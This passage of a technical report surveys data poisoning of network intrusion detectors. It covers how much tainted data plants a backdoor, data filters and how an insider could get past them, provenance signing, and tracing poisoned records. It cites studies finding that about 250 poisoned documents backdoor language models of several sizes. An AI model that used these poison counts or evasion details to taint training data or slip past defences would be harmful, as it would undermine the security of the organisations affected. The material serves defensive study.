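Converting percentages in this way assumes that the share of poisoned data determines whether an attack works. If the number of poisoned records matters instead, a large network is much less safe than the table suggests.

Whether the share or the number of tainted records matters depends partly on the detector. For the detector with a centre and a radius, the attacker's share of the data limits how far the centre can move, because ordinary records pull the average back. The number matters for the nearest-neighbour detector in the water-plant study, since five close matches are enough to blind it in a dataset of any size.

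For neural networks and decision trees that learn from traffic, the evidence doesn't show whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned records or their number. Severi and colleagues and Spelter and colleagues increased the amount of poison while keeping the rest of each dataset the same, so both rose together. Separating their effects would require keeping the poisoned records fixed while adding clean traffic.

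In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but about 250 were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

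*SilentCall* (2026) found the same pattern when giving a smaller language model additional training, but more poisoned examples were needed, so the number varies even among language models. Across 161 runs, no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Backdoors became common from about 1,000.

These results are only a point of comparison for network detectors. A poisoned document contains hundreds of words that the attacker can choose freely, while a traffic record is a short row of numbers that has to describe a possible connection. The training also differs, because the network in Spelter and colleagues' experiment could train on each poisoned record up to 50 times.

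In the invented network, the brute-force backdoor that worked every time would take about 650 tainted records if their number is what matters for traffic classifiers, or 14,000 if their share of the training data is what matters. One machine produces 650 records in roughly three hours and 14,000 in just under three days. Both amounts are small compared with the 140,000 records that a machine supplies to each training window, so a cap that held every machine to its normal volume would allow either through.

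The difference matters more for the attack that required no editing. An employee with one computer probably can't poison 0.1% of a network-wide dataset, but might be able to supply a fixed number of poisoned points over a few weeks. Until someone runs the experiment on network traffic, relying on a large training set to dilute the poison would be unwise.

### Old recordings and simulated attackers

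None of these experiments measured poisoning on a company's working network. Most, including some of the newest, used public datasets that are at least eight years old. Researchers reuse these datasets because labelled attacks are scarce and shared data makes results comparable. In the botnet tests, classifiers trained on clean data were about 99.9% accurate, which is much better than a security team should expect on its own traffic. It is hard to know whether a backdoor would be easier or harder to plant in a messier dataset.

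The simulated attackers also had advantages. Severi and colleagues gave theirs 15% of the recording that supplied the test data, which amounted to a labelled sample of traffic from the victim's own network. Most of the studies added the poison directly to the training set, so the attacker didn't have to avoid an existing detector, explain strange traffic to an analyst or guess which weeks of data the next model would use.

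The simulated defenders had advantages too. In both contamination studies, they used labelled attacks to set their alert thresholds, and in the water-plant study those labels were guaranteed to be correct. A real intruder who had been inside for months could have contaminated the data used to set the threshold as well as the training data. The contamination results may therefore understate the damage, while the backdoor results probably overstate how easily an insider could succeed.

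A security team can get better evidence about its own detector by retraining it on a copy of the training data with recorded attacks added, in amounts that one machine could supply, and then testing it on other attacks of the same kind. This test can show whether a tiny amount of contamination makes the detector miss most of those attacks, which scores on clean data would not reveal.

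## Can tainted traffic be filtered out when no clean sample exists?

To remove attack traffic from training data, a filter needs some idea of what clean traffic looks like, but that is what the detector was meant to learn from the data. Filtering methods therefore assume that tainted records differ from clean ones in a particular way, such as being rare, brief or unlike the rest. An insider who can make that assumption false can usually get past the filter.

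*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) showed that some assumption about the data is unavoidable, because without information about its structure, nobody can tell a backdoor from a naturally occurring pattern. Suppose a classifier learns that connections with a certain unusual rhythm are always harmless. The rhythm might come from the company's backup software or from an insider's trigger, and the training data alone can't show which. The paper's detection method assumes that the backdoor is the strongest pattern in the data.

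### Letting time slices vote

Many attacks last minutes or hours, while ordinary traffic continues for weeks. Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues (2008), in *Casting out Demons*, used this difference to clean training data without any labels. They divided 300 hours of web traffic into three-hour slices and trained a small anomaly detector, which they call a micro-model, on each. The 100 micro-models then voted on every packet in the next 100 hours of traffic. The packet's score is the share of votes that call it abnormal:

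score = (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w₁₀₀L₁₀₀) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w₁₀₀)

L is 1 if a micro-model calls the packet abnormal and 0 if it calls it normal. The weights w can all be equal, or each can be the number of packets its micro-model trained on. If the score exceeds a threshold V, the system removes the packet. The final detector trains on the remaining packets.

An attack that occurred in 10 of the 100 slices would taint 10 micro-models. The other 90 would probably still label it abnormal, giving it a score of 0.9. If votes count equally and V is 0.35, one of the values tested, the vote removes any attack that has tainted fewer than 65 micro-models.

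Cretu and colleagues tested this on real traffic to three web servers, using two detectors that examine packet contents. The first, Anagram, caught none of the attacks when it trained on uncleaned data, because that data contained the same attacks. After training on data cleaned by the vote, Anagram caught all of them on all three servers, with false-positive rates of at most 0.34%. The second detector, Payl, improved less, catching between 61% and 87% of attacks after cleaning. Its false-positive rate also rose on two of the servers, in one case from 0.8% to 6.6%.

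The test traffic contained only 250 attack packets, all from variants of an attack on forum software. The researchers also chose the voting threshold that gave the best detection, which requires some known attacks to measure detection against. The method needs no clean training sample, but a company without confirmed attacks would have to guess the threshold.

### An intruder in every slice

The vote fails against an attacker who is active most of the time. When Cretu and colleagues put one attack packet into every slice and into the data to be cleaned, Anagram's detection rate fell from 100% to between 29% and 38%. False positives hardly changed, so operators would have had no obvious sign of trouble.

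The 28-day window of the invented network contains 224 three-hour slices. With V at 0.35 and equal votes, an intruder's traffic would survive if it appeared in at least 146 of them, or a little over 18 days of continuous activity. The vote could still remove the traffic of an intruder who had been inside for the median 14 days, but not that of one who had been there for 122 days. If the detector were as easily tainted as Anagram, one connection per slice might be enough.

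The proposed remedy is for sites to share models of the traffic they have removed as abnormal. Each site then deletes anything in its own training data that matches another site's model. In tests with one poisoned server and two unpoisoned ones, this restored detection to 100%. Subtracting the shared models from the local one took less than half a minute but roughly doubled or tripled the false positives, because traffic that is abnormal at one site can be routine at another. Rechecking the packets themselves avoided the extra false positives but took between 11 and 33 minutes.

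Sharing should work well against an attacker who uses the same tools on many organisations, if some of them were not attacked for long. It is less useful against an employee who misuses their own account, since no other company will have seen that behaviour. If the collaborating sites are branches of one company, an intruder may be present in all of them. Cretu and colleagues also warn that a dishonest participant could share a model that makes others delete legitimate traffic.

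One suggestion is to send disputed packets to a shadow server, a closely monitored copy of the real one, to see whether they cause an attack. This saves analysts from checking each packet, but it can't identify harmless traffic that an insider sends only to widen the baseline of normal traffic.

### Firewall rules learned from live traffic

A web application firewall checks requests before they reach a website or internal web application. *WAPP* describes one that learns which inputs each field normally receives and blocks everything else. In its tests, a little tainted traffic was enough to spoil the learning when nothing filtered the data.

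Rules learned from 990 clean requests blocked all ten test attacks on the username field of a practice application. When malicious requests made up 0.2% of the training data, or about two requests, the rules admitted 17% of the attacks on average. At 0.5%, or about five requests, they admitted half, and at 1% they admitted all ten. The researchers classify the rules as "degraded" at 0.2% and "broken" at 0.5%. The poisoning caused no false alarms on the small set of legitimate usernames used for testing. The rules for a free-text comment field were broken even without poisoning, because ordinary comments contain much of the same punctuation as attacks.

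The researchers then tested seven trust signals on a different dataset of 1,080 clean and 116 poisoned records. They measured resilience by combining the share of attacks that the rules admit with the share of rules that admit at least one attack. Resilience rose from 53% without filtering to 90% with all seven signals, compared with 62% for an older method of profiling web requests. The signals left 40 of the 116 poisoned records in the data, but they also stopped the system from writing rules for rarely used pages and limited which characters the rules allowed.

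An insider could satisfy most of these signals:

| Trust signal | Usual setting | Contribution to resilience | Could an insider satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack alerts | Ban a source after three | 0.097 | Yes, with traffic that existing rules miss |
| Successful response from the application | Required | 0.097 | Yes, with a working account |
| Different source addresses | At least 50 per page | 0.009 | Yes, if colleagues already use the page |
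| Number of requests | At least 50 per page | 0.009 | Yes, even from one machine |
| Spread over time | At least 12 hours | 0.009 | Yes, by waiting a day |
| Cap on requests per address | Off; 30 when on | 0 | Yes, with several machines |
| Special characters common in the field | In at least 90% of values | 0.149 | Only by supplying most of the field's values |

The contributions are averages over all 128 combinations of signals. Source diversity and spread over time added very little, although both sound like good protection against a single insider. The address count covers everyone who uses a page, so on a busy page an insider's colleagues provide the needed addresses. An insider would need many addresses only for a page that few others use.

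The researchers also simulated an attacker who used 60 addresses over more than 12 hours to get a forbidden character into the rules. The attack met the address and time requirements, but the character never appeared in more than half of the field's values, so the 90% rule kept it out. An insider could evade that rule on a field that hardly anyone else uses.

The same rule blocks a lot of legitimate input. With the default settings, the firewall rejected 12 of 15 legitimate usernames in one test and every legitimate comment in another. It would reject a comment for containing a comma. Lowering the requirement from 90% to 10% let through all 43 usernames in a further test while still blocking all 13 real attacks. But an insider would then need to supply only about a tenth of a field's values, which one machine could do on a server that ten machines use equally.

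### Records that are hard to learn

Masakuna and colleagues judge a record by how a neural network responds to it, not by when it arrived or who sent it. Their method, Bopeto (Lingala for "hygiene"), trains an autoencoder on the uncleaned data but stops after ten rounds, while the network is still changing quickly. After each round, it measures how similar the network's reconstruction of each record is to the original. This similarity tends to rise steadily for normal records, because the network sees many like them, but tends to fluctuate for unusual ones.

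If s(t) is the similarity after round t, the change in that round is s(t) − s(t−1). A record's score is the standard deviation of these changes over the ten rounds. An isolation forest flags unusual scores by how easily they separate from the rest, and the system deletes those records. Any detector can then train on the remaining data, and nobody has to estimate beforehand how much of the traffic is tainted.

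Across eight detectors and ten datasets, including several of network attacks, Bopeto removed up to 100% of the contamination and kept at least 90% of the normal data. F1 scores rose by 11.2% on average, but the gain varied widely. On one simulated network dataset, F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.80 for the local outlier factor detector and from 0.60 to 0.70 for an autoencoder. On three other network datasets, the autoencoder didn't improve.

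Bopeto became less reliable when contamination exceeded about 23% of the data. An insider would need hundreds of machines to reach that level in a network-wide model, but could easily exceed it in a baseline built from one machine. The method also always deletes some data, even when all of it is clean. The tests used recorded attacks as contamination, so they don't show how well Bopeto would catch harmless-looking traffic chosen to shift a baseline.

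### Looking for unusual groups

Other filters sort records into clusters and treat the largest one as clean. Zhang, Cushing and Grosso (2022), in *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks*, did this with system calls, the requests a program makes to its operating system. Their filter keeps records that have at least 100 others nearby, along with records at the edges of these dense regions, and deletes the rest. Poisoning had cut their detector's accuracy to as little as 50%, no better than guessing. For one attack, filtering restored it to 84%, compared with 85% before poisoning.

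An insider could try to get past this filter by sending enough similar records to form a dense cluster. If the filter finds more than one cluster, however, it alerts a human expert instead of cleaning the data automatically. This is a sensible safeguard for a single program with fairly uniform behaviour, but an office network has many kinds of normal traffic and would probably trigger it constantly. The datasets contained between 91 and 173 recordings of each attack, so the experiments provide little evidence about an insider who sends many more.

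Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, developed a filter for traffic with many clusters. They tested it on the backdoor attack against a botnet classifier described earlier, in which the attacker adds a pattern to correctly labelled harmless traffic. It works in five steps:

1. Pick the four features, out of about 1,100, that best separate harmless from malicious traffic. An effective trigger is likely to use these.
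2. Group the traffic labelled harmless into clusters based on those features.
3. Assume that the largest cluster is clean, and train a model on it together with the traffic labelled malicious.
4. Add the clusters that the model predicts best, 5% of them at a time, and retrain after each addition.
5. Stop when 80% of the clusters are in, and treat the remainder as suspicious.

Poisoned clusters tend to come last because a model that hasn't learned the trigger predicts them badly. Discarding the suspicious clusters reduced the average attack success rate to between 0% and 6.5%, even when up to 5% of the data was poisoned. F1 scores were between 86% and 97%. More poisoned records passed the filter when the trigger was designed to resemble ordinary traffic, though that attack was weaker to begin with.

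The researchers also tried keeping the suspicious records but replacing their most important features with values from the clusters they had accepted. This preserved more information about unusual traffic and gave fewer false alarms on the botnet data, but the attack's success rate rose to as much as 11%.

Assuming that the largest cluster of traffic is clean is reasonable when only one of the thousands of machines contributing data is hostile. But when an insider supplies most of a machine's baseline, the largest cluster may be the insider's traffic. The robust detector ANTIDOTE has the same weakness.

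### A panel of models at the entrance

A company can also check new data before adding it to the training set. In *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (2026), Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz tested this on program files rather than network traffic. They trained three models on a separate part of their data. One examines the distribution of bytes in a file, another its text and software libraries, and the third its structure. A file enters the training set only if all three models agree.

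This panel stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered malicious files and accepted 84.5% of the clean data. Nearly all the protection came from the structural model, which caught 94.2% alone, while the other two caught 25.0% and 18.4%. The panel would be much weaker against an attacker who could imitate normal file structure.

When the researchers added poisoned files directly to the training set with false "benign" labels, lightly altered files did the most harm. They made up 2.85% of the data and cut the share of malware that the main detector caught from 94.7% to 86.0%. When the most heavily altered files made up 6.73% of the data, the detector still caught 93.1%. Part of that difference may come from the alert threshold, because the detector trained on lightly altered files also raised far fewer false alarms than before. According to Dolejš and colleagues, the structural model recognises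 the light alterations well too.

The panel's own training data has to be trustworthy. A separate batch of traffic from the same network and the same months would probably contain the same intruder, and all three models in the panel could learn to accept the intruder's traffic. Data from another organisation or an earlier period would make the panel more independent, but the panel would then reject more traffic that is normal only at this company.

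### Repair with a small trusted sample

Spelter and colleagues look for a backdoor after training. They use a small, carefully checked sample, which they assume is clean, to train a second model of the same design to imitate the first. They then compare how easily changes to a single feature can fool each model.

For each feature, the test searches for the smallest change that makes a model classify most attack records as harmless. It tries adding a fixed amount, substituting a fixed value, and copying values from harmless traffic. Ordinary models are also easy to fool through some features, so testing the suspect model alone would flag models that have no backdoor. Its results are therefore compared with those of a reference model. If a tiny change to connection duration fools only the suspect model, the backdoor probably uses duration.

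In one test, the poisoned feature had the highest difference score, 1.07, well above the next highest at 0.67. In another, it ranked second at 0.89, behind an unpoisoned feature at 0.91. Investigators can therefore use the method to shortlist suspect features, but not to identify the poisoned one with certainty.

The defender can then delete training records that match the suspected trigger and train again. If the original data is unavailable, the defender can disable the parts of the network that respond most strongly to the trigger and briefly retrain it on clean data that wasn't used in the original training. Spelter and colleagues tested this second repair on five backdoors that hide password-guessing attacks, each planted with a different amount of poison. After the repair, four of them hid no more than 3% of the attacks. The fifth, planted by poisoning 0.005% of the training data, still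 hid about a quarter. That was the smallest amount of poison that had produced a backdoor that worked every time, and the researchers don't explain the exception.

The comparison and the repair both need trusted data, possibly a lot of it. Severi and colleagues tried a different repair method on the botnet classifier and found that a clean set equal to 1% of the training data was not enough. With 5%, attack success fell from about 0.65 to 0.30, and with 10% it fell further but not to zero. For the invented network, 5% would be 14 million verified records.

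The trusted sample also has to be very pure. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite tests on images in which five defences of this kind failed when less than 1% of their supposedly clean data was poisoned. A single bad image among 100 made one of them worse than random selection.

Han and colleagues need far fewer examples because they also use some that are known to be poisoned. Their filter compares each training image with 20 verified clean images (two from each of ten classes) and two verified poisoned ones. Against attacks designed to make a model misclassify one chosen image, it found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images on average and wrongly removed at most about 1% of the clean ones. It was less effective against backdoors, reducing the attack success rate from about 90% to between 13% and 46%.

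A security team that has investigated a break-in may have confirmed examples of both clean and tainted traffic, so the filter could suit network data. But it depends on an image-comparison model trained on a separate public dataset, and nobody has shown that an equivalent for company traffic would work as well. The clean examples also need to cover every class. When the researchers chose them at random, the filter wrongly removed between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images instead of about 200. For a network, this suggests verifying a few records from each kind of machine rather than many from one office.

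### What the filters throw away

The methods depend on different assumptions, and most of them remove legitimate data:

| Method | What it assumes | What it catches | Legitimate data lost or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting by time slice (Cretu and colleagues) | Attacks appear in a minority of slices | Short attacks | Anything that appears in few slices |
| Trust signals (*WAPP*) | Attackers can't supply most of a field's values | Inputs with unusual characters | 2% of structured requests; up to all free-text comments |
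| Early training behaviour (Masakuna and colleagues) | Tainted records are rare and hard to learn | Scattered attack records | Up to 10% of normal records |
| Density (Zhang and colleagues) | Normal behaviour forms one dense cluster | Isolated attack records | Isolated normal records |
| Growing a clean set (Severi and colleagues) | The largest cluster is clean | Backdoors in harmless traffic | Up to 20% of clusters, or altered features |
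| Panel of models (Dolejš and colleagues) | The panel's own training data is sound | Heavily altered malware | 15.5% of clean data |
| Comparison with a reference model (Spelter and colleagues) | A small sample is clean | Backdoors that use identifiable features | None if the defender repairs the model directly |

In the invented network, a filter that deleted 10% of normal records would remove 28 million from each training window. Random deletion would hardly matter, because most traffic is repetitive, but filters mainly delete unusual records, so the detector loses behaviour that it already has few chances to learn. A weekly backup that fits into one three-hour slice would appear in 4 of the 224 slices. Unless it resembled other traffic, almost every micro-model would classify it as abnormal and the vote would remove it. The vote would keep the traffic of an insider who connected every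 three hours, because it would appear in every slice.

Cretu and colleagues remove rare traffic, including the random parts of web cookies, because it is of little use for modeling how a site normally behaves. Masakuna and colleagues note that removing odd but harmless records can even improve a detector. Both arguments are plausible for random noise, but they are weaker for rare events that matter to the business. If a filter deletes the monthly payroll run from the training data, analysts will get used to closing the alert it causes every month, and they will be more likely to miss someone stealing payroll data that day.

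Setting the removed records aside would be safer than deleting them. Nobody can read 28 million records, but reviewing them by cluster is more realistic. Severi and colleagues found about 700 clusters in one experiment, so the suspicious fifth would be roughly 140. An analyst could look at a few records from each and ask the machines' owners to explain the traffic. This would help identify the backup and the payroll run, although an insider who owns one of those machines could lie.

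## What can provenance records prove about training data?

Data provenance, a verifiable history of where data came from and who changed it, can show whether a stored record is still the one that the sensor wrote. This is a narrower question than whether the record belongs in the training data, which a filter has to infer from the record's content, but provenance can answer it with much more certainty. An insider who edits stored data then leaves evidence, but one who only sends traffic does not, because the sensor's record of that traffic is unaltered.

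The provenance graphs that MirGuard analyses record activity on a machine, so they differ from data provenance. The "provenance-based" intrusion detectors in *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) look for attacks in such graphs, and *SecTracer* (2025) uses similar information to work out how an intruder got in.

### From the sensor to the training run

The mechanism relies on cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short number computed from a piece of data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct different data with the same one. A signature ties the hash to whoever holds a particular private key. Stokes, England and Kane (2021), in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, adapted a Microsoft system for authenticating news media to training data. Applied to network traffic, the steps would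 be roughly these:

1. The sensor groups its records into batches, perhaps one an hour, and hashes each batch.
2. It signs the hash, along with its own name and the time.
3. Every program that transforms the data, for instance by computing features or adding labels, signs an entry with the hashes of its input and output and a pointer to the previous entry.
4. An append-only ledger links the entries in order, so changing an old one breaks the links after it.
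5. Before training, the pipeline recomputes the hashes, checks the signatures and follows the pointers back to the sensor. If anything fails to match, training stops.

In the hypothetical network of 2,000 machines, an hourly batch would hold about 417,000 records, and each 28-day training window would contain 672 batches. The ledger matters because a signature's timestamp comes from a local clock, which an attacker may have changed. Stokes and colleagues point out that a ledger preserves the order in which entries arrived.

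### How one altered record shows up

A single hash for a whole batch shows that something changed, but not where. A Merkle tree hashes records in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value, the root, covers the whole batch.

A toy version with four records shows the effect. Each record is just a number of bytes sent. To combine two values, multiply the first by 3 and the second by 7, add the results and keep the last three digits. An insider then changes the third record from 410 to 400:

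| | Original | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Records | 62, 77, 410, 950 | 62, 77, 400, 950 |
| First pair | 725 | 725 |
| Second pair | 880 | 850 |
| Root | 335 | 125 |

The root no longer matches the signed value of 335, so training stops. If the pipeline kept the intermediate values, an investigator can see that the first pair is intact and the change is in the second. An insider could easily find another edit that restores the root to 335 with this toy formula, but a real hash function makes that infeasible. If one tree covered all 280 million records in the invented window, proving that a particular record belonged to it would take at most 29 hashes.

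Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, shows why it is worth catching such small edits. The study trained a model to recognise vehicles by sound, then changed the labels of 48 truck recordings, 0.5% of the dataset, to "car". The model went on to mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so missing every one of them could cost at most about three percentage points of accuracy. A rare kind of network attack could disappear from a classifier in the same way. (The 48 recordings were about a quarter of the trucks in the training set, so the attack was less tiny than 0.5% suggests.)

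Dahme's defence puts each recording's label into a Merkle tree, and the training program aborts if even one label has changed. But Dahme builds the tree after the features are ready, so any labels changed before then would pass the check.

### Tampering before the signature

How soon a record is signed therefore matters. *From Alerts to Intelligence* (2025), which describes a detector that reads computer logs, assumes that nobody has tampered with the logs and suggests tamper-evident logging against attackers who could. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system, called Nitro. Many logging tools queue events before protecting them, which gives an intruder who has just taken over the machine a moment to alter them. Nitro immediately adds each event to a running integrity tag and then overwrites the key it used, so an intruder who arrives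 a moment later can't produce a valid tag for an altered version.

The guarantee covers only events logged before the takeover. Afterwards, the intruder can add false events to the log with valid tags. A network sensor on its own hardware is safer, since an intruder on an office computer would also have to break into the sensor.

There is also a trade-off between speed and precision. One earlier system tagged every event separately, which increased running time by 40%. Another used one tag for everything and could not locate a change. Nitro saves a tag periodically, which narrows down the location with little overhead. Under heavy load, the systems that Zhao and colleagues compared with Nitro lost between 31% and 98% of their logs. A baseline trained on such a log could be badly skewed even though every remaining record was genuine.

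### Official guidance

Joint guidance published by the NSA and its partners in May 2025 recommends much the same chain. It advises organisations to keep provenance in a signed, append-only database so that no single party can alter data unnoticed. They should sign the original data, and anyone who revises it should sign the revision, which is added as a new entry. At the start of each training run, the organisation should check the database's certificate. If the check fails, it should abort the training and audit the whole database.

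The guidance also tells organisations to protect data from insiders from the moment they take it in. This is good advice against an insider with write access, unlike the guidance's rule that gradual change is probably drift. But someone who poisons a baseline by sending traffic acts before the organisation takes the data in. The guidance does recommend checking a dataset for malicious material before taking it in, and not storing anything suspicious. A security team can't follow the second part literally, because it needs suspicious traffic as evidence, so it would have to store that traffic separately from the training data.

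Much of the supply-chain advice concerns data from third parties, and all three of the specific risks it describes involve the web. For example, someone can buy an expired domain that an image dataset still links to, in some cases for as little as $60, and replace the images. Two of the remedies might carry over to internal traffic:

- **Agreement between sources.** The guidance suggests trusting web content only if it appears on many sites. A pipeline could similarly accept a new pattern into a shared baseline only after several unrelated machines produce it, at the cost of excluding legitimate activity that only one machine performs.
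- **Unpredictable timing.** Wikipedia could randomise the order of its snapshots so that vandals can't time their edits. A company could vary its retraining dates, which would hinder attackers like the one Kravchik and colleagues describe, who has to know when the detector retrains. It would do little against an intruder who sends the same traffic every day.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and agencies from seven other countries published further guidance in October 2025 and updated it in March 2026. The guidance says that hashes and signatures check data only against its published source, so they miss anything that happened before publication. It describes tracking every change since a dataset's creation as still in development. It recommends quarantining and testing data from outside the organisation, but does not extend this advice to data the organisation collects itself.

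### Tools for signing data and models

Most of the available tools come from software security, where the aim is to prove that a program came from the expected source code. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) outlines how they fit together. The in-toto framework defines a format for signed statements about each step in a supply chain. SLSA, a set of specifications for software builds, uses that format to record how a file was produced. Sigstore replaces long-lived signing keys with temporary ones tied to existing identities, and lists the signatures in a public log.

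Model signing applies the same methods to trained models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released its signing tool in April 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March of that year. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI working group, explained the need for signing on the foundation's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). One example was an insider attack in which interns sabotaged other interns' training jobs by corrupting a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. When the job restarted from the corrupted copy, the finished model was less accurate.

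Tools for datasets are less mature. As of July 2026, the foundation was still planning dataset signing, though Maruseac expects it to need few changes because the tool already treats a model as a folder of files. *Sentry* (2025), a research system, authenticates both datasets and models. The foundation is also looking for a way to keep all the claims about a model in one file. One proposal gives each claim its own line, but someone could then delete a line.

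*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) comes closest to covering a whole pipeline. (It is unrelated to MITRE's catalogue of the same name.) The system hashes everything that enters or leaves each stage and runs the work in a protected area of the processor, which signs a description of what happened. In preliminary tests on two language models, this added less than 8% to training time. The tests used prepared datasets, so they don't measure the overhead of signing a continuous stream of traffic.

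A signed provenance record is only a claim by whoever signed it. In *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, describes the general form of the claim as being that a model came from a certain process and certain inputs, "as attested by identity A". The reader has to decide whether to trust A. CoSAI also advises signing a model as soon as training ends. Otherwise, an insider could alter the model before publication, and the later signature would cover the altered version. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) adds that proof of how something was built should not automatically count as proof that it is safe.

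### Genuine records of hostile traffic

Stokes and colleagues conclude that provenance mitigates "one class" of data poisoning, in which someone alters data after its publisher has signed it. The accounts employee's large, harmless transfers are outside that class, and they pass every check because the log of them is accurate.

A compromised sensor can sign false readings with its own key, and someone who steals the key can do the same from elsewhere. *PECR* (2026) presents a method for deciding which network vulnerabilities to fix first. The method compares signed measurements with independent traffic records. According to the paper, a compromised official source could still submit plausible falsehoods.

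*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) suggests separating the parts of a log entry that the service provider produces from the parts that the client supplies, such as file names, because an attacker can choose the client's parts. This separation is useful when a language model reads the logs and might mistake an attacker's text for instructions. It is harder to apply to connection records, because the sensor measures the number of bytes but the machine's user chooses that number.

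### Limiting each source's share

Provenance can still help against this kind of poisoning, because a pipeline can use it to limit how much data any one machine contributes. Suppose the invented organisation caps each machine at 0.1% of the network-wide training window, or 280,000 records, which is twice a typical machine's output. A hijacked machine that sent ten times its usual traffic would produce 1.4 million records, and the pipeline would exclude 1.12 million of them. An attacker would need at least ten machines to supply 1% of the data.

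The cap also affects honest machines that produce many records. A backup server that produced 5% of all records would have its records cut to one in fifty. Choosing them at random would preserve the server's common behaviour but could drop rare behaviour, much as the filters do.

A cap does little to protect a server's baseline if only a few machines use the server, and nothing if the baseline is built from one machine. If a backdoor depends more on the number of malicious records than on their share of the training data, it might need only a few hundred, and the cap would let those through.

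The pipeline must also be able to tell machines apart. *SecTracer* assumes that an attacker may forge the network address in a packet, and the simulated attacker in *WAPP* used 60 addresses. With a cap per address, such an attacker would get 60 times the limit. Tying the cap to a device certificate or a physical network port would be safer, though an attacker who actually controls 60 machines would still get 60 times the limit.

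### Removing a compromised machine's data

Provenance is probably most useful after someone discovers a break-in. If investigators in the invented network find that an intruder has controlled one machine for 28 days, they have 140,000 records to remove before retraining. With reliable source and time information, they can remove those records with a simple database query and keep the other 99.95% of the training window. Without that information, they might have to discard the whole month.

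The team also has to find everything made from those records. If the organisation retrained on days 7, 14, 21 and 28, the four models were trained on 35,000, 70,000, 105,000 and 140,000 of the intruder's records. Replay buffers and stored features may also contain copies. Maruseac describes how this search could work in future: a team marks a dataset as unfit, and software lists every model that needs retraining. That requires a signed history for every dataset and model, which few organisations are likely to have yet.

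Removing all 140,000 records also deletes the records of the machine owner's legitimate work. This hardly affects the network-wide model, but the machine's own baseline loses all the data in its window. If the organisation keeps logs for 90 days, it can rebuild that baseline from the 62 days before the break-in, as long as it has dated the break-in correctly.

Data provenance can't show when an intrusion began, because the intruder's records look as valid as the owner's. Investigators have to reconstruct the intrusion, and a different kind of provenance, the graph of system events, can help. If they conclude that the intruder arrived 14 days ago when it was actually 28, they will remove 70,000 records and leave 70,000 behind.

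### Tracing an error to its source

Sometimes a team knows only that its model made a suspicious mistake, such as classifying an obvious attack as harmless. Several research methods work backwards from the mistake to the training data. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) tries to identify which of several data owners caused the mistake.

Training adjusts a model's parameters slightly in response to each record. UTrace compares the direction of that adjustment with the direction that would make the mistake more likely. It does this at several saved points during training and adds up the results:

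record's score = η₁c₁ + η₂c₂ + … 

Here c is the similarity of the two directions, from −1 to 1, and η is the size of the training steps at that point. An owner's score is the average score of their k highest-scoring records. Averaging over all the records would let an owner hide a few poisoned ones among thousands of harmless ones.

The tests divided data among ten owners, up to four of them hostile. In a test on malware files, UTrace identified 98.4% of the owners responsible for a backdoor, compared with 5.9% for an older method that removes each owner's influence in turn and looks for a change. That approach has trouble when two owners hold similar poison, because removing one leaves the other's in place. On images, the results depended heavily on the attack:

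| Attack on images | Hostile owners identified, one hostile | Four hostile |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with false labels | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| False labels for one subgroup | 72.2% | 24.0% |
| Clean-label, aimed at one chosen image | 50.0% | 0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The clean-label attacks most resemble what an insider with append access could do, and they were the hardest to trace. But these figures come from a strict threshold meant to avoid false accusations. UTrace also ranks the owners, and for the clean-label attack on a chosen image, it always ranked a hostile owner first. An investigator could use the ranking to decide which machine to examine, without treating it as proof.

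It is unclear how well this would work with 2,000 machines instead of ten owners. If the threshold's target false-positive rate of 0.1% carried over, each trace would wrongly flag about two machines. The method also relies on most owners being honest. Tracing starts from a confirmed mistake, so if a poisoned detector misses an attack, another tool or a person has to notice the miss first.

*Delta-Influence* (2024) looks for individual records instead of owners. It can start from a single affected example, and retraining without the records it found removed the effects of several poisoning attacks. Other researchers try to avoid retraining by "unlearning", which adjusts a finished model to cancel the influence of particular records. *MUBox* (2025) found that unlearning's success varied considerably with the type of attack, even when the model's owner had already identified the poisoned data.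 For a detector that the organisation retrains from scratch every week, deleting the records and retraining seems the better choice.

Neither approach is certain to work if some of the poison has not been found. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) uses γ for the fraction of bad records that the defender has found. The investigators who misdated the break-in found 70,000 of the 140,000 bad records, so γ would be 0.5, and the retrained model would still learn from the other half. *Potion* (2024) reports that, in an earlier benchmark of this problem, all but one of the leading unlearning methods failed, and that one had limited success and badly damaged the model.

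An auditor may also want evidence that the retraining left out the deleted records. Methods that examine a finished model can usually show only that it used certain data. *Training Witnesses* (2026) proposes checking a random sample of the training process to prove that a model did not use certain data. In the invented network, this could confirm that the new detector never trained on the 70,000 records the investigators removed, but not that they removed every record they should have.

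## Who should be able to change the data, the labels and the model?

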